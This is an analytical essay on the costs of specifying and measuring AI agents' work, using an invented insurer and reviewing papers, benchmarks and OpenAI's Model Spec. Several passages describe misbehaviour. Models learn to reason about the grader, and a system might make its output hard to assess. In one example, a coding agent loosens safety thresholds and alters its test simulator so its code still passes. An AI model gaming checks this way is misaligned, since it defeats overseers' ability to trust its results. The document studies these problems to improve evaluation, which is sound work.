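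Neither experiment varied the number of measures, so the objection needs a further step. *Physics of RL*, an online essay with a mathematical toy model, offers a possible one. A model can learn a separate skill for each training environment, or it can learn to reason about the grader, which may help in all of them. As the environments become more numerous and varied, reasoning about the grader is reinforced across all of them, and in the toy model it eventually prevails over the separate skills. This requires that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the ordinary skills. The essay describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic. A commenter points out that if reasoning about the grader only helps a model that already has the skill for a given environment, it may not be worth learning.

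Better evidence may come from Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test arguments like the one about varied environments against actual training runs. The method could in principle show whether a new measure improves the work or mainly strengthens the habit of looking for the grader.

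Wang and Huang conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, a system might gain more by making its output hard to assess than by improving it. If a claims agent attached forty pages of reasoning to every refusal, most reviewers would be unable to assess its decisions, even if it never tampered with the evaluation software. In that case, evaluators might not be able to keep up by adding measures.

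The effect of a new measure depends largely on how a deployer, such as the insurer, uses it. A measure influences the system's behaviour if the insurer uses it in training or to decide which version of the agent to keep. The system has much less opportunity to adapt to a measure used only for checking. The argument for restricting a measure in this way is close to Holmström and Milgrom's case for weak incentives. However, the insurer then can't use the measure to improve the agent without losing some of the protection against such adaptation.

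In the worst version of the objection, training on a third measure makes the invented four-dimension system wholly driven by the signal. Total quality is then 1.73, still above the 1.66 it had with two measures, but the worst dimension falls from 0.14 to zero. The insurer should therefore train on the third measure if the value of the work is the sum of its dimensions, but keep that measure for checking if a single neglected dimension can make the work worthless.

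## The cost of stating the objective

Someone at the insurer has to work out whether to value a claims decision by the sum of its scores on each dimension or by its lowest score alone, and then tell the system. Specification cost covers this kind of work for every dimension. The work consists of discovering what the deployer wants, setting the trade-offs, and writing the result in a form the system follows.

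Finding out what an organisation wants is slow because much of it exists only in its employees' habits. A handler who telephones bereaved families probably won't mention doing so unless someone asks about such a case. Trade-offs, such as between speed and fraud detection, need a decision from people with authority over all the departments involved.

Writing a specification includes testing whether the system follows it, as well as drafting the text. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text to it, and the models still depart from it. Training can lag behind the document or teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that fail in new situations. A claims desk needs a much shorter document but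 would still have to do this testing.

### How many constants the trade-offs need

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the standard work on multi-attribute utility theory, the mathematics of choosing between options that differ in several respects. The decision-maker scores each attribute from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), then combines the scores using constants that reflect how much each attribute matters. In the simplest case the total is a weighted sum, which needs n constants for n attributes.

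A weighted sum is correct only if the attributes contribute independently, which can be tested by comparing two systems that score the same on each attribute. Suppose half of the first system's refusals are correct and lawfully explained, and the other half are neither. Half of the second system's refusals are correct but unlawfully explained, and the other half are wrong but lawfully explained. Both systems score 50% on each attribute, so a weighted sum values them equally. The insurer would probably prefer the first system, because the second never produces a refusal it can send, so a weighted sum is wrong for these two attributes.

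Keeney and Raiffa's *multilinear* form allows for such interactions. It requires only that the decision-maker's attitude to gambles on any one attribute doesn't depend on the levels of the others. The formula has a constant for each attribute and for each combination of two or more attributes, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 constants for n attributes. With ten attributes, that is 1,023 instead of 10.

| Dimensions | Constants with no interactions | With interactions between pairs only | With every combination |
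|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 28 | 127 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |
| 115 | 115 | 6,670 | about 4 × 10³⁴ |

The last row shows the minimum number of dimensions for an agent with twenty tools when half of all pairs of tools interact. If the insurer spent $2,000 of staff time (an invented figure) to agree on each constant, its seven dimensions would cost $14,000 with no interactions, $56,000 with interactions between pairs of dimensions, and $254,000 with interactions among every combination of them.

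Even with interactions, n constants are enough if the same kind of independence holds for every group of attributes as well as for each attribute singly, because those constants determine the strength of all the interactions. For example, the insurer might value a correct refusal with an unlawful explanation at 0.1, a wrong refusal with a lawful one at 0.1, and a refusal with neither fault at 1. The interaction must then be worth the remaining 0.8. But this form requires all interactions to go the same way, so it can't represent an insurer for whom legality and correctness are worth more together while speed partly makes up for a cold tone.

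In practice, a deployer would probably state constants only for the few interactions it suspects. That keeps the cost close to the left-hand side of the table, but any interaction nobody suspected adds to the residual loss.

### Learning weights from choices

An insurer can infer how much each factor should count in a claims decision from a series of choices between two handled claims. People can usually say which of the two they prefer, even though most can't state a weight directly, such as 8% for tone.

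An answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit of information, which sets a minimum number of questions. If the weights on seven dimensions are whole percentages that add up to 100, there are about 1.7 billion possible sets. Identifying one of them takes at least 31 answers, because 30 answers can distinguish only about 1.1 billion. For fourteen dimensions, the minimum is 56. This minimum therefore grows roughly in line with the number of dimensions.

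Reaching the minimum requires every question to halve the remaining possibilities and every answer to be reliable. If a handler's answers match her considered view only 80% of the time, each answer carries about 0.28 bits, and the minimum for seven dimensions rises to roughly 110. The choice of questions also matters. Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak, in *Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011), studied items that can be placed in d-dimensional space and that a person ranks by distance from an ideal point. An algorithm that chose each comparison based on earlier answers could rank n items with a number of comparisons that grew like d log n, instead of the n log n needed without such structure.

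A panel of handlers would need perhaps two days to make a few hundred comparisons. So the insurer can learn the weights quickly if it has a complete list of dimensions, it knows that they don't interact, and the handlers agree with one another. Completing the list and finding the interactions take more work, because a comparison can't reveal a dimension on which the two claims don't differ.

### How much information a safe objective needs

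The comparison method works because the value of one outcome helps to predict the value of another. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens when the value of one outcome does not help to predict the value of another. It studies *consequentialist* objectives, which score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. A designer conveys such an objective to a system, which learns about its environment and does whatever scores highest.

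In their example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could patch this fault once it knew of it, but there are too many possible faults to list and exclude in advance.

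An outcome counts as catastrophic in their model if its value is below a safety threshold. They set the threshold below the value of acting without any information and above the value of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless, but a superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen reward might change the world beyond recognition.

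Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's wishes that a safe objective must contain:

**bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]**

V is the safety threshold. The baseline b is the expected value when a capable system maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes, plus half the standard deviation of that value. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments a capable system might face, that the system could bring it about if it tried. The attainability p is the highest of these average chances.

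The factor in square brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. It grows as b shrinks, because safe outcomes are then rarer. The factor 1/p reflects the need for a contingency plan. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so identifying one safe outcome isn't enough. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the system would have to go through about a million of them, on average, to find one it could bring about.

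With the invented values V = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bracket comes to 2.33 bits. Multiplying by a million gives a minimum of about 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, roughly the length of a short novel in plain text. Making b ten times smaller would raise the minimum only to about 4.0 million bits, while making p ten times smaller would raise it to 23 million. The theorem gives a lower bound, so an objective that meets the minimum can still be unsafe.

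Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far larger. For the coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and test logs, and specifying one might take terabytes. A contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, and they consider millions of terabytes prohibitive.

The paper doesn't give enough support for its terabyte figure. It interprets the bracket as growing with the information needed to find *any* safe outcome, which can be much less than a full description of one requires. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, finding a safe one takes about ten bits, however long its description. With a threshold of 0.5, the bracket reaches a terabyte only if b is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That is conceivable if nearly all possible records are meaningless noise, but it's an assumption about how rare safe outcomes are, which the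 paper doesn't measure.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. If they were, a system that learned it was right to pay one burst-pipe claim could infer nothing about an otherwise identical claim for a dollar more, and the objective would have to list a value for each outcome. The theorem also assumes that the designer's wishes are unrelated to which outcomes the environment permits.

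A second theorem relaxes the independence between outcomes by sorting them into groups, with the same value inside each group and no relation between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of attaining at least one outcome in a group, which is usually higher. Marklund and colleagues argue that this might not help much, because if outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together, the chance for the group is no better than for one member.

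That argument is less convincing for ordinary delegated work. "The claim was paid correctly within a week" covers an enormous number of records, and at least one of them is attainable on most days. If the most attainable group had a one-in-ten chance, the same formula would give about 23 bits instead of 2.3 million. The bound is most worrying for a very capable system in an environment where good outcomes have little in common. The bound also doesn't cover objectives defined directly in terms of actions. Much of insurance law works this way, for example by forbidding insurers to refuse a claim without a reasonable investigation.

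They also prove that a crude objective can be useful if the system is limited in how hard it optimises. Here the system is rewarded for scoring well and penalised for departing from its harmless, uninformed starting behaviour. However little information the designer conveys, some objective and some level of optimisation pressure above zero will do better than the starting behaviour. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. A designer can't learn from the theorem how to find that level of pressure or how large the gain will be.

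A deployer can therefore restrict a system instead of specifying its task in more detail. An insurer might let the agent pay claims under $500 but never refuse one, and would then need few rules about refusals. It would also lose the saving on every claim the agent had to pass to a person. Allianz limits both the size of the claims its spoiled-food agents handle and their authority to decide them. The agents handle small claims and leave the payout decision to a person.

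### Reaching agreement on many objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats specification as a conversation. People and AI systems exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of every objective differ by no more than a small margin ε. For M objectives and A participants, Nayebi argues that in the worst case any method of communicating needs at least on the order of

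**M × A² × log(1/ε) bits**

even if all the participants are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and want to cooperate.

The proof constructs a hard case in which each participant holds a private number and all of them must agree on a scaled total. Two participants must exchange about log(1/ε) bits to agree to within ε. Nayebi counts these bits for every pair and then again for every objective, because each objective involves fresh numbers and nothing learned about one objective helps with another.

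For a small task, the bound is tiny. With seven objectives, a margin of 1%, 95% certainty and four participants (the claims, legal and customer-service departments and the AI system), the proof's count comes to about 230 bits, the size of about 30 characters of plain text. The result matters when the number of objectives is enormous, for instance if every state of the world needed its own objective.

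The squared term looks too pessimistic because it relies on counting each pair's conversation separately. In the hard case, one participant could collect a rounded number from each of the others and send back the total, so communication would grow only a little faster than the number of participants. Nayebi also plays this term down in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of this work, but does so because AI systems need to agree with people and not with one another. Nayebi concludes that the number of values is the main bottleneck.

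The summary describes further bounds that grow with the number of distinguishable states an objective depends on. That number often increases exponentially with the task's complexity. The cost of agreeing about rare events can also grow exponentially for participants with limited computing power. Nayebi advises deployers to keep the set of values small and to concentrate on the parts of the task where safety is most at stake. He is optimistic about narrow uses such as coding agents.

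Agreement may also be more than a deployer needs. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) constructs problems in which two parties can find the best action by exchanging at most two bits. If they exchange views until they reach lasting agreement, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of observations each might have made. With 1,024 possible observations, a party could send its own in ten bits. These problems were specially built, but they suggest a less demanding aim for the insurer, which needs the agent to make the right decision on a burst pipe but doesn't need it to share all of the claims department's beliefs about pipes.

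### The economics of writing less

Lawmakers face a similar choice about how much to write in advance. A *rule* fixes the law's content in advance, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A *standard*, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves the content to whoever applies it later. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for judges reviewing what they did. People are also more likely to act as the law intends when they can find out at little cost what it requires.

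A rule usually costs more to write than a standard but less to apply, so the better choice depends on how often the situation arises. In an invented example, an insurer spends $20,000 to research, write and test a rule that separates slow leaks from sudden ones, then $0.10 a claim to apply it. A standard such as "refuse only leaks that a careful owner would have noticed" costs $2,000 to write and $1.50 a claim to check. The rule becomes cheaper overall after about 12,900 claims, which takes about two and a half years at 5,000 claims a year. For an event that produces 40 claims a year, a rule with the same costs would take more than three centuries to pay off, and the policy wording would change long before then.

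In the net-value formula, the rule adds to the one-off cost *F*, and the standard adds to the verification cost *v* on each claim. An AI system changes the comparison because it can interpret a standard in seconds for almost nothing, but the insurer still has to judge whether the interpretation is acceptable. The insurer can check a sample if the system interprets the standard the same way every time, but may have to check every refusal if small changes in a customer's wording alter the result.

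Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. "Refuse every leak older than 14 days" is short and crude, but it's still a rule. It would wrongly refuse a leak hidden inside a sealed wall and wrongly pay for one that the owner ignored for a week. So a short set of instructions isn't necessarily flexible, and a deployer who shortens a document may replace good rules with bad ones.

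In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (2002), Pierpaolo Battigalli and Giovanni Maggi model contracts in which every element costs something to write. The parties can save money by leaving out the exceptions, which makes the contract *rigid*, or by leaving out the instruction altogether, which gives the agent *discretion*.

Suppose each condition or instruction costs the insurer $3,000 to write and test. Adding the exception "unless the customer has asked for written contact only" to the instruction "Telephone before refusing a claim over $5,000" would then cost another $3,000. The insurer should leave the exception out and accept the more rigid instruction if calling such customers would cost it $1,000 over the life of the document, but write the exception if the calls would cost $20,000 in complaints. The layout of the letters may need no instruction if the agent's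 choice is nearly as good as the insurer's.

A deployer therefore loses little by leaving decisions to the agent where the agent's default is close to what the deployer wants. As models improve, the best instructions should become shorter on ordinary matters, but they may not on matters where the insurer wants something unusual.

### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI recently made this trade on a large scale. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that the company's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, had grown to 63 pages by early 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI defended explicit rules, arguing that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values. It also argued that rules compress many separate judgements into one piece of guidance and make behaviour more predictable, and that "the cost of ambiguity increases" as models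 become more capable and act more independently.

Seven months later, on October 29, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that faithfulness is the foundation and requires the model to understand what people intend and value instead of following their words literally.

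OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it did so because the best way to answer varies with a user's language, culture and circumstances, and the user's own feedback and context are the evidence of what they prefer. A universal style rule would be overinclusive, in Kaplow's term, because it would apply to many users whom it doesn't suit.

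This saves OpenAI the work of agreeing on style rules, keeping them consistent and revising them. Some rules were no longer needed anyway, such as the one telling models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, which newer models learn to do in training.

Other work falls to the people who check the results later. A short program can test whether a model follows a rule that answers should have no more than five bullet points. But if the rule is that an answer should suit the particular user, an evaluator has to read the user's history and judge what would suit them, and two evaluators may disagree. Users also do some of the specifying. Infobae describes an example from the Spec in which a person asks for help comparing job offers. The model may assume that they still want predictable hours, as they once mentioned, provided that it states the assumption and lets them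 correct it. The person then has to check whether the assumption is out of date.

The revision replaced some detail with judgement, but it also added detail. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer thezvi found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. The new one has several extra pages on using context and a new section on supporting human oversight and correction. Besides guidance on style, OpenAI removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. It cut instructions where it trusts the model's default behaviour and wrote new ones where better memory and access to personal data had raised new questions.

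One of those questions concerns a user who asks the model to order chicken pad thai. The model can see from an old email that the user has a severe peanut allergy, which the user has never mentioned to it. Under the Spec, the model should ideally ask before ordering. Ignoring the allergy is wrong, and so is adding a note to the restaurant without telling the user, because that passes on private information. Few people would derive all three verdicts from the word "care". thezvi objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases, and finds this one odd because pad thai normally contains peanuts. If the objection is right, OpenAI has put work into writing examples that leave much of the judgement to be checked later.

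### Relying on what the model already knows

A deployer might reply that most of this effort is no longer needed, because language models already know most ordinary preferences, can ask when an instruction is unclear, and can draft the specification themselves. The lower bounds above depend on cases where one preference reveals nothing about another, but a model that knows one customer dislikes being called a liar can guess that the next will too.

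This is largely true of ordinary preferences, which is a good reason not to write them down. The insurer doesn't need to tell a current model that a refusal letter should be polite. But some choices are specific to the insurer. Two well-run insurers could make them differently, so a model that defaults to the typical answer will be wrong for at least one of them.

Letting the system ask questions helps, and Marklund and colleagues list it among the ways to reduce what a designer must specify at the start. Its value depends on whether the system asks when it needs to. In an example with invented numbers, 3,000 of the desk's 100,000 claims depend on a point that the instructions leave open. The agent guesses wrongly on half of these, at a loss of $40 each, and answering a question takes $2 worth of a handler's time.

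| What the agent does | Cost of answering | Loss avoided | Net gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Asks about exactly the 3,000 unclear claims | $6,000 | $60,000 | $54,000 |
| Asks about 10,000 claims, including 1,000 unclear ones | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Asks about 40,000 claims, including all the unclear ones | $80,000 | $60,000 | −$20,000 |

The insurer can improve on these figures by turning answers into rules. If 500 claims raise the same question about charging scooters, a handler needs to answer it only once. The answer then becomes part of the specification, so someone has to check that it fits the 500th claim as well as the first.

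Questions can also reduce disagreement. OpenAI reports that its staff could often reach real consensus once they had written the trade-offs precisely enough to make their differences concrete. A model that finds two conflicting instructions and asks which should prevail would help a claims department reach consensus in the same way, and would probably find more conflicts than a committee would.

A model can draft a 200-page claims manual, with a proposed constant for every pair of dimensions, in a few minutes. That removes most of the work of writing, but the insurer's managers still have to read the manual and decide whether they agree with it. If they approve it unread, they leave the choices to the model. If the same model then handles the claims, it may also mishandle situations that it failed to anticipate in the manual. The insurer would do better to test the draft on its strangest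 old files, chosen by people who remember what went wrong.

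## The cost of measuring performance

An old claims file is useful for testing an agent only if someone knows what the right decision was. The recorded decision may be wrong even if the customer never complained. Establishing the right answers is often the most expensive part of measurement. The deployer also has to define the measure, check that it measures what it is meant to, run it and keep it up to date.

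### What goes into one measure

Suppose the invented insurer wants to know how often its agent decides claims wrongly. The claims manager first has to define "wrongly", including whether a correct refusal with an unlawful reason counts. The panel then decides 2,000 closed claims afresh, with two experienced handlers reading each claim and a third settling disagreements. Their verdicts are the *ground truth*, the answers the insurer treats as correct. At the desk's cost of $30 a claim, two readings of every claim cost $120,000. If the handlers disagree on 15% of the claims, the third reading adds $9,000.

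Next, someone has to check the verdicts against independent evidence, such as the outcomes of customers' appeals. Running the measure takes little work for payment amounts, which software can compare, and more for letters, which someone has to read. The insurer also has to update the set of answers, because each new policy wording makes some of them out of date.

The result is still imprecise. If the agent gets 2% of the 2,000 claims wrong, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the insurer can only be fairly confident that the true error rate is between 1.4% and 2.6%, or 1,400 to 2,600 wrong decisions a year. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it would take 8,000 claims.

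Experts also disagree about the right answers. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews research on grading written legal answers, including a 1968 experiment in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, a single professor's grade had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. A standard formula connects the two figures. If one grader's reliability is r, the average of k graders has a reliability of

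**k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

With r = 0.58, the average of two graders' scores has a reliability of 0.73, the average of three has 0.81, and it takes seven graders to exceed 0.9. Having seven graders read each of 2,000 claims would cost the insurer $420,000. A scoring guide that raised r to 0.8 would reduce the number of graders needed to three. Nagl reports that such guides raise agreement, especially when an expert writes them for the specific task, but that graders still differ in severity and interpret the same criteria differently. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the graders share.

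### The average cost and the cost of one more

A handler who is already rereading a file to check the payment can mark the tone of the letter in another minute or two. The second measure therefore costs much less than the first. But some measures have to be tested in combination, which makes each addition more expensive than the last. A simple formula covers both effects:

**total cost = A + cK + dP**

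A is the cost of the shared data, c is the cost of defining and scoring each of the K measures, and d is the cost to the deployer of testing each of the P pairs of measures that interact. In the invented example below, A is $120,000, c is $5,000 and d is $2,000.

| Measures (K) | Average cost, no interactions | Cost of the last one added | Average cost, half of all pairs interact | Cost of the last one added |
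|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $45,000 | $5,000 | $46,000 | $7,000 |
| 7 | $22,143 | $5,000 | $25,143 | $11,000 |
| 16 | $12,500 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 50 | $7,400 | $5,000 | $31,900 | $54,000 |

When measures interact, the average cost per measure falls until there are about 16 measures and then rises. An insurer that used the average to budget for one more measure would set aside about twice what it needed at seven measures, where the eighth costs $12,000, and far too little at fifty, where the next costs $55,000. Wang and Huang assume that a deployer is in the lower right of this table when they argue that testing costs more with every added tool.

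Two features of a task need to be tested together when a fault appears only in their combination. The agent might handle water damage well and Polish letters well but make mistakes on water-damage claims written in Polish. Five claim types and four languages make twenty combinations. Testing 2,000 claims for each combination would take 40,000 claims, although 2,000 are enough to measure the overall rate.

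Sharing data between measures also fails for rare events. If the agent reveals another person's medical details once in 5,000 claims, a sample of 2,000 has about a two-in-three chance of containing no such case. A privacy measure therefore needs its own data, perhaps files designed to prompt the agent to disclose such details.

### What one hospital pays for 162 metrics

The best cost estimate for an institution comes from human health care. For *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (2023), Saraswathula, Merck and colleagues interviewed staff at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore about the quality data the hospital reported to government and independent rating organisations in 2018. They counted the hours spent on each type of metric and excluded spending on improving care.

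The hospital reported 162 different metrics. Preparing them took an estimated 108,478 person-hours a year, roughly the work of 54 full-time employees. Staff cost about $5.04 million and vendors another $0.60 million, in 2022 dollars. On average, each metric took about 670 hours and cost $35,000 a year.

The cost per metric varied widely by type. Metrics calculated from hospitals' bills to insurers cost $37,554 each, those that staff extracted from patients' charts cost $33,871, and electronic metrics cost $1,902. Saraswathula and colleagues had not expected the billing-based metrics to be the most expensive. Hospitals already have billing data for another purpose, so data that a deployer already holds can evidently still take a lot of work to turn into a measure. The figure for electronic metrics is based on only four, which may have covered unusually simple matters.

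At the hospital's average, the invented insurer's gross saving of $2.9 million would pay for about 83 metrics. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because one hospital's average doesn't show how costs grow as metrics are added. Johns Hopkins might save much less than $35,000 by dropping one metric if the same staff and data serve several. Judging by the electronic figure, a deployer whose system already records its work in a structured form could pay far less.

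### Evaluations of professional work

Researchers increasingly evaluate AI systems on professional work with *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a grader checks one by one. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) instead asked experts which of two pieces of work was better, for tasks from 44 occupations. *ProfBench* (2025) used rubrics in several professional fields. Newer evaluations each focus on one kind of work: coding in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), auditing in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), law in *JudgmentBench* (2026), medicine in *ClinConsensus* (2026), and long research reports in *DRBench Pro* (2026).

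| Evaluation | Material | Expert labour |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 1,320 tasks | An average of five expert reviews of each task, then 109 minutes to grade a piece of work |
| *ProfBench* | 15 to 60 criteria per task | 10 to 20 hours per task |
| Lu and colleagues | 150 tasks | More than 40 hours per task |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Audit workpapers with reference answers and rubrics | About 1,100 hours in all |
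| *JudgmentBench* | 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons on 30 tasks | 51 lawyers, whose time was worth about $48,500 |
| *ClinConsensus* | 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each | Two independent groups of experts to check the grading |
| *DRBench Pro* | 3,695 criterion checks on 12 reports | Ten PhD-level annotators, two per check and a third for disagreements |

Much of this labour goes into checking the measure. Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which sells a coding agent, produced 150 tasks that took more than 6,000 hours of work from developers who maintain the open-source projects involved. Each developer tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a valid but unusual solution to see whether it would wrongly fail. They also had to write four solutions of different quality to confirm that the scores separated them. Even experts often write poor first drafts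 of criteria. In ProfBench, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement.

The price of expert judgement depends heavily on who counts as an expert. JudgmentBench values a law firm's time at $1,000 an hour and the time of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour. Its average of about $16 per judgement would be quite different with another mix of lawyers.

Some costs recur with every system tested. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 gradings per model. They estimated that an expert's first grading of a task cost $86, about a quarter of the $361 it would cost to have an expert do the task. If every grading took that long, grading one model would cost about $170,000. Later gradings of the same task are probably faster, which would lower the total, but the $86 is based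 on median wages, and these experts, who had 14 years of experience on average, may earn more.

For that money, two experts agreed 71% of the time on which piece of work was better. FinancialAuditBench reports no agreement figure, because its auditors developed much of their feedback in discussion. Discussion may well have produced better answers, but it leaves no estimate of how much a second group of auditors would have differed.

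Published evaluations are free and help a deployer choose a model, but they can't replace measuring performance on the deployer's own task. Patwardhan and colleagues, for instance, excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, private data or communication between people, and much of claims handling involves all three.

### Code that passes the tests

Software performance is unusually quick to measure, because automated tests can check a program in seconds. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a real problem from an open-source project and counts it as solved if the agent's code passes the project's tests. Lu and colleagues cite experiments in which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would reject much of the code that passes.

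In its March 2026 study, METR asked four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 code changes written by AI. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written a change. They said whether they would merge it (accept it into the project) and, if not, gave their main reason.

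Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests.

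Some rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other code or failed to fix the original problem. METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. These estimates required extrapolation beyond the available task lengths, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

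METR doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what the agents could do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style faults. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks and were reviewing old problems, some of which they may have recognised. All five models are now well behind the best available, so the figure of one half is not an estimate for current agents. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening over time, but this evidence disappeared when METR considered only the best model at each date.

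*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) uses field data from October 2026 to compare proposed changes to the files that configure servers and networks. Within the same project, changes by agents whose involvement was not disclosed were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human changes. Across all projects, these agents had the higher merge rate, with 87.4% of 27,842 changes merged against 78.9% of 199,343 human changes. The higher overall rate seems to reflect which projects use agents, so an organisation that compared only the two totals would reach the wrong conclusion.

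These were real decisions, and people may have corrected the agents' work first, so the rates aren't directly comparable with METR's. Merging is also a partial metric, because maintainers can see that code is untidy by reading it but have to run it to learn whether it is fast. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes in which coding agents claimed to make software faster. Of 30 merged changes whose speed the researchers measured, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 made no significant difference or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown whether the change worked.

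### Faulty tests and their upkeep

OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified after finding flaws in it and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, a total of 1,430 reviews, and classed 249 as broken. Neither group checked the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so some of those may be broken too.

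OpenAI found four main types of fault. Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions, so correct solutions failed. Some instructions left out requirements that a model couldn't reasonably infer, and others were misleading. Some tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. The engineers chose this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it in 4.1%. It is the most worrying fault for a deployer because it makes a system look better than it is.

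If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. At least ten percentage points of the 80.3% score must therefore have come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

Replacement benchmarks also need upkeep. Cognition published FrontierCode in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that gives a score of zero to runs in which an agent looked up the solution online, and reports that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. Scores from different versions can't be compared safely, so a deployer that tracks a system over time has to keep running the old version or retest the old system on the new version.

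### Using AI models as graders

A deployer can avoid most of the cost of expert grading by having an AI model grade instead. In DRBench Pro, AI grading cost $0.27 per report and $629 for all 2,304 evaluations. The twelve reports that people checked had about 308 criteria each. If that number was typical, each verdict on a criterion cost about a tenth of a cent. At that price, a deployer can apply hundreds of criteria to every output, which no panel of experts could do.

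Using an automated grader is a saving only if its verdicts are good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%). They still recommend grading by human experts, and they offer automated grading for only some of their published tasks.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee et al., 2026) compared AI graders with physicians on five clinical tasks. The best of three commercial models matched the physicians' agreement with one another on three of the five. On one set of diagnostic cases, the same responses averaged 74% from Gemini, 59% from GPT-5 and 57% from Claude, so a hospital with a pass mark of 70% would have accepted or rejected the system depending on which grader it used. A fixed correction for each grader's severity wouldn't help, because Claude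 was the harshest of the three on another task and the most lenient on a third. Newer models have since replaced these and may grade better.

Calibration, which means adjusting a grader to match experts, took few examples. Buckley and colleagues trained a small open model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points. For the diagnostic cases, training on 93 scored responses from two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%, while agreement between physicians was 67%. Putting scored examples in the grader's instructions, which avoids training the model, didn't work consistently. To confirm that so few examples were enough, the researchers assembled a far larger set of 9,217 physician scores from seven studies.

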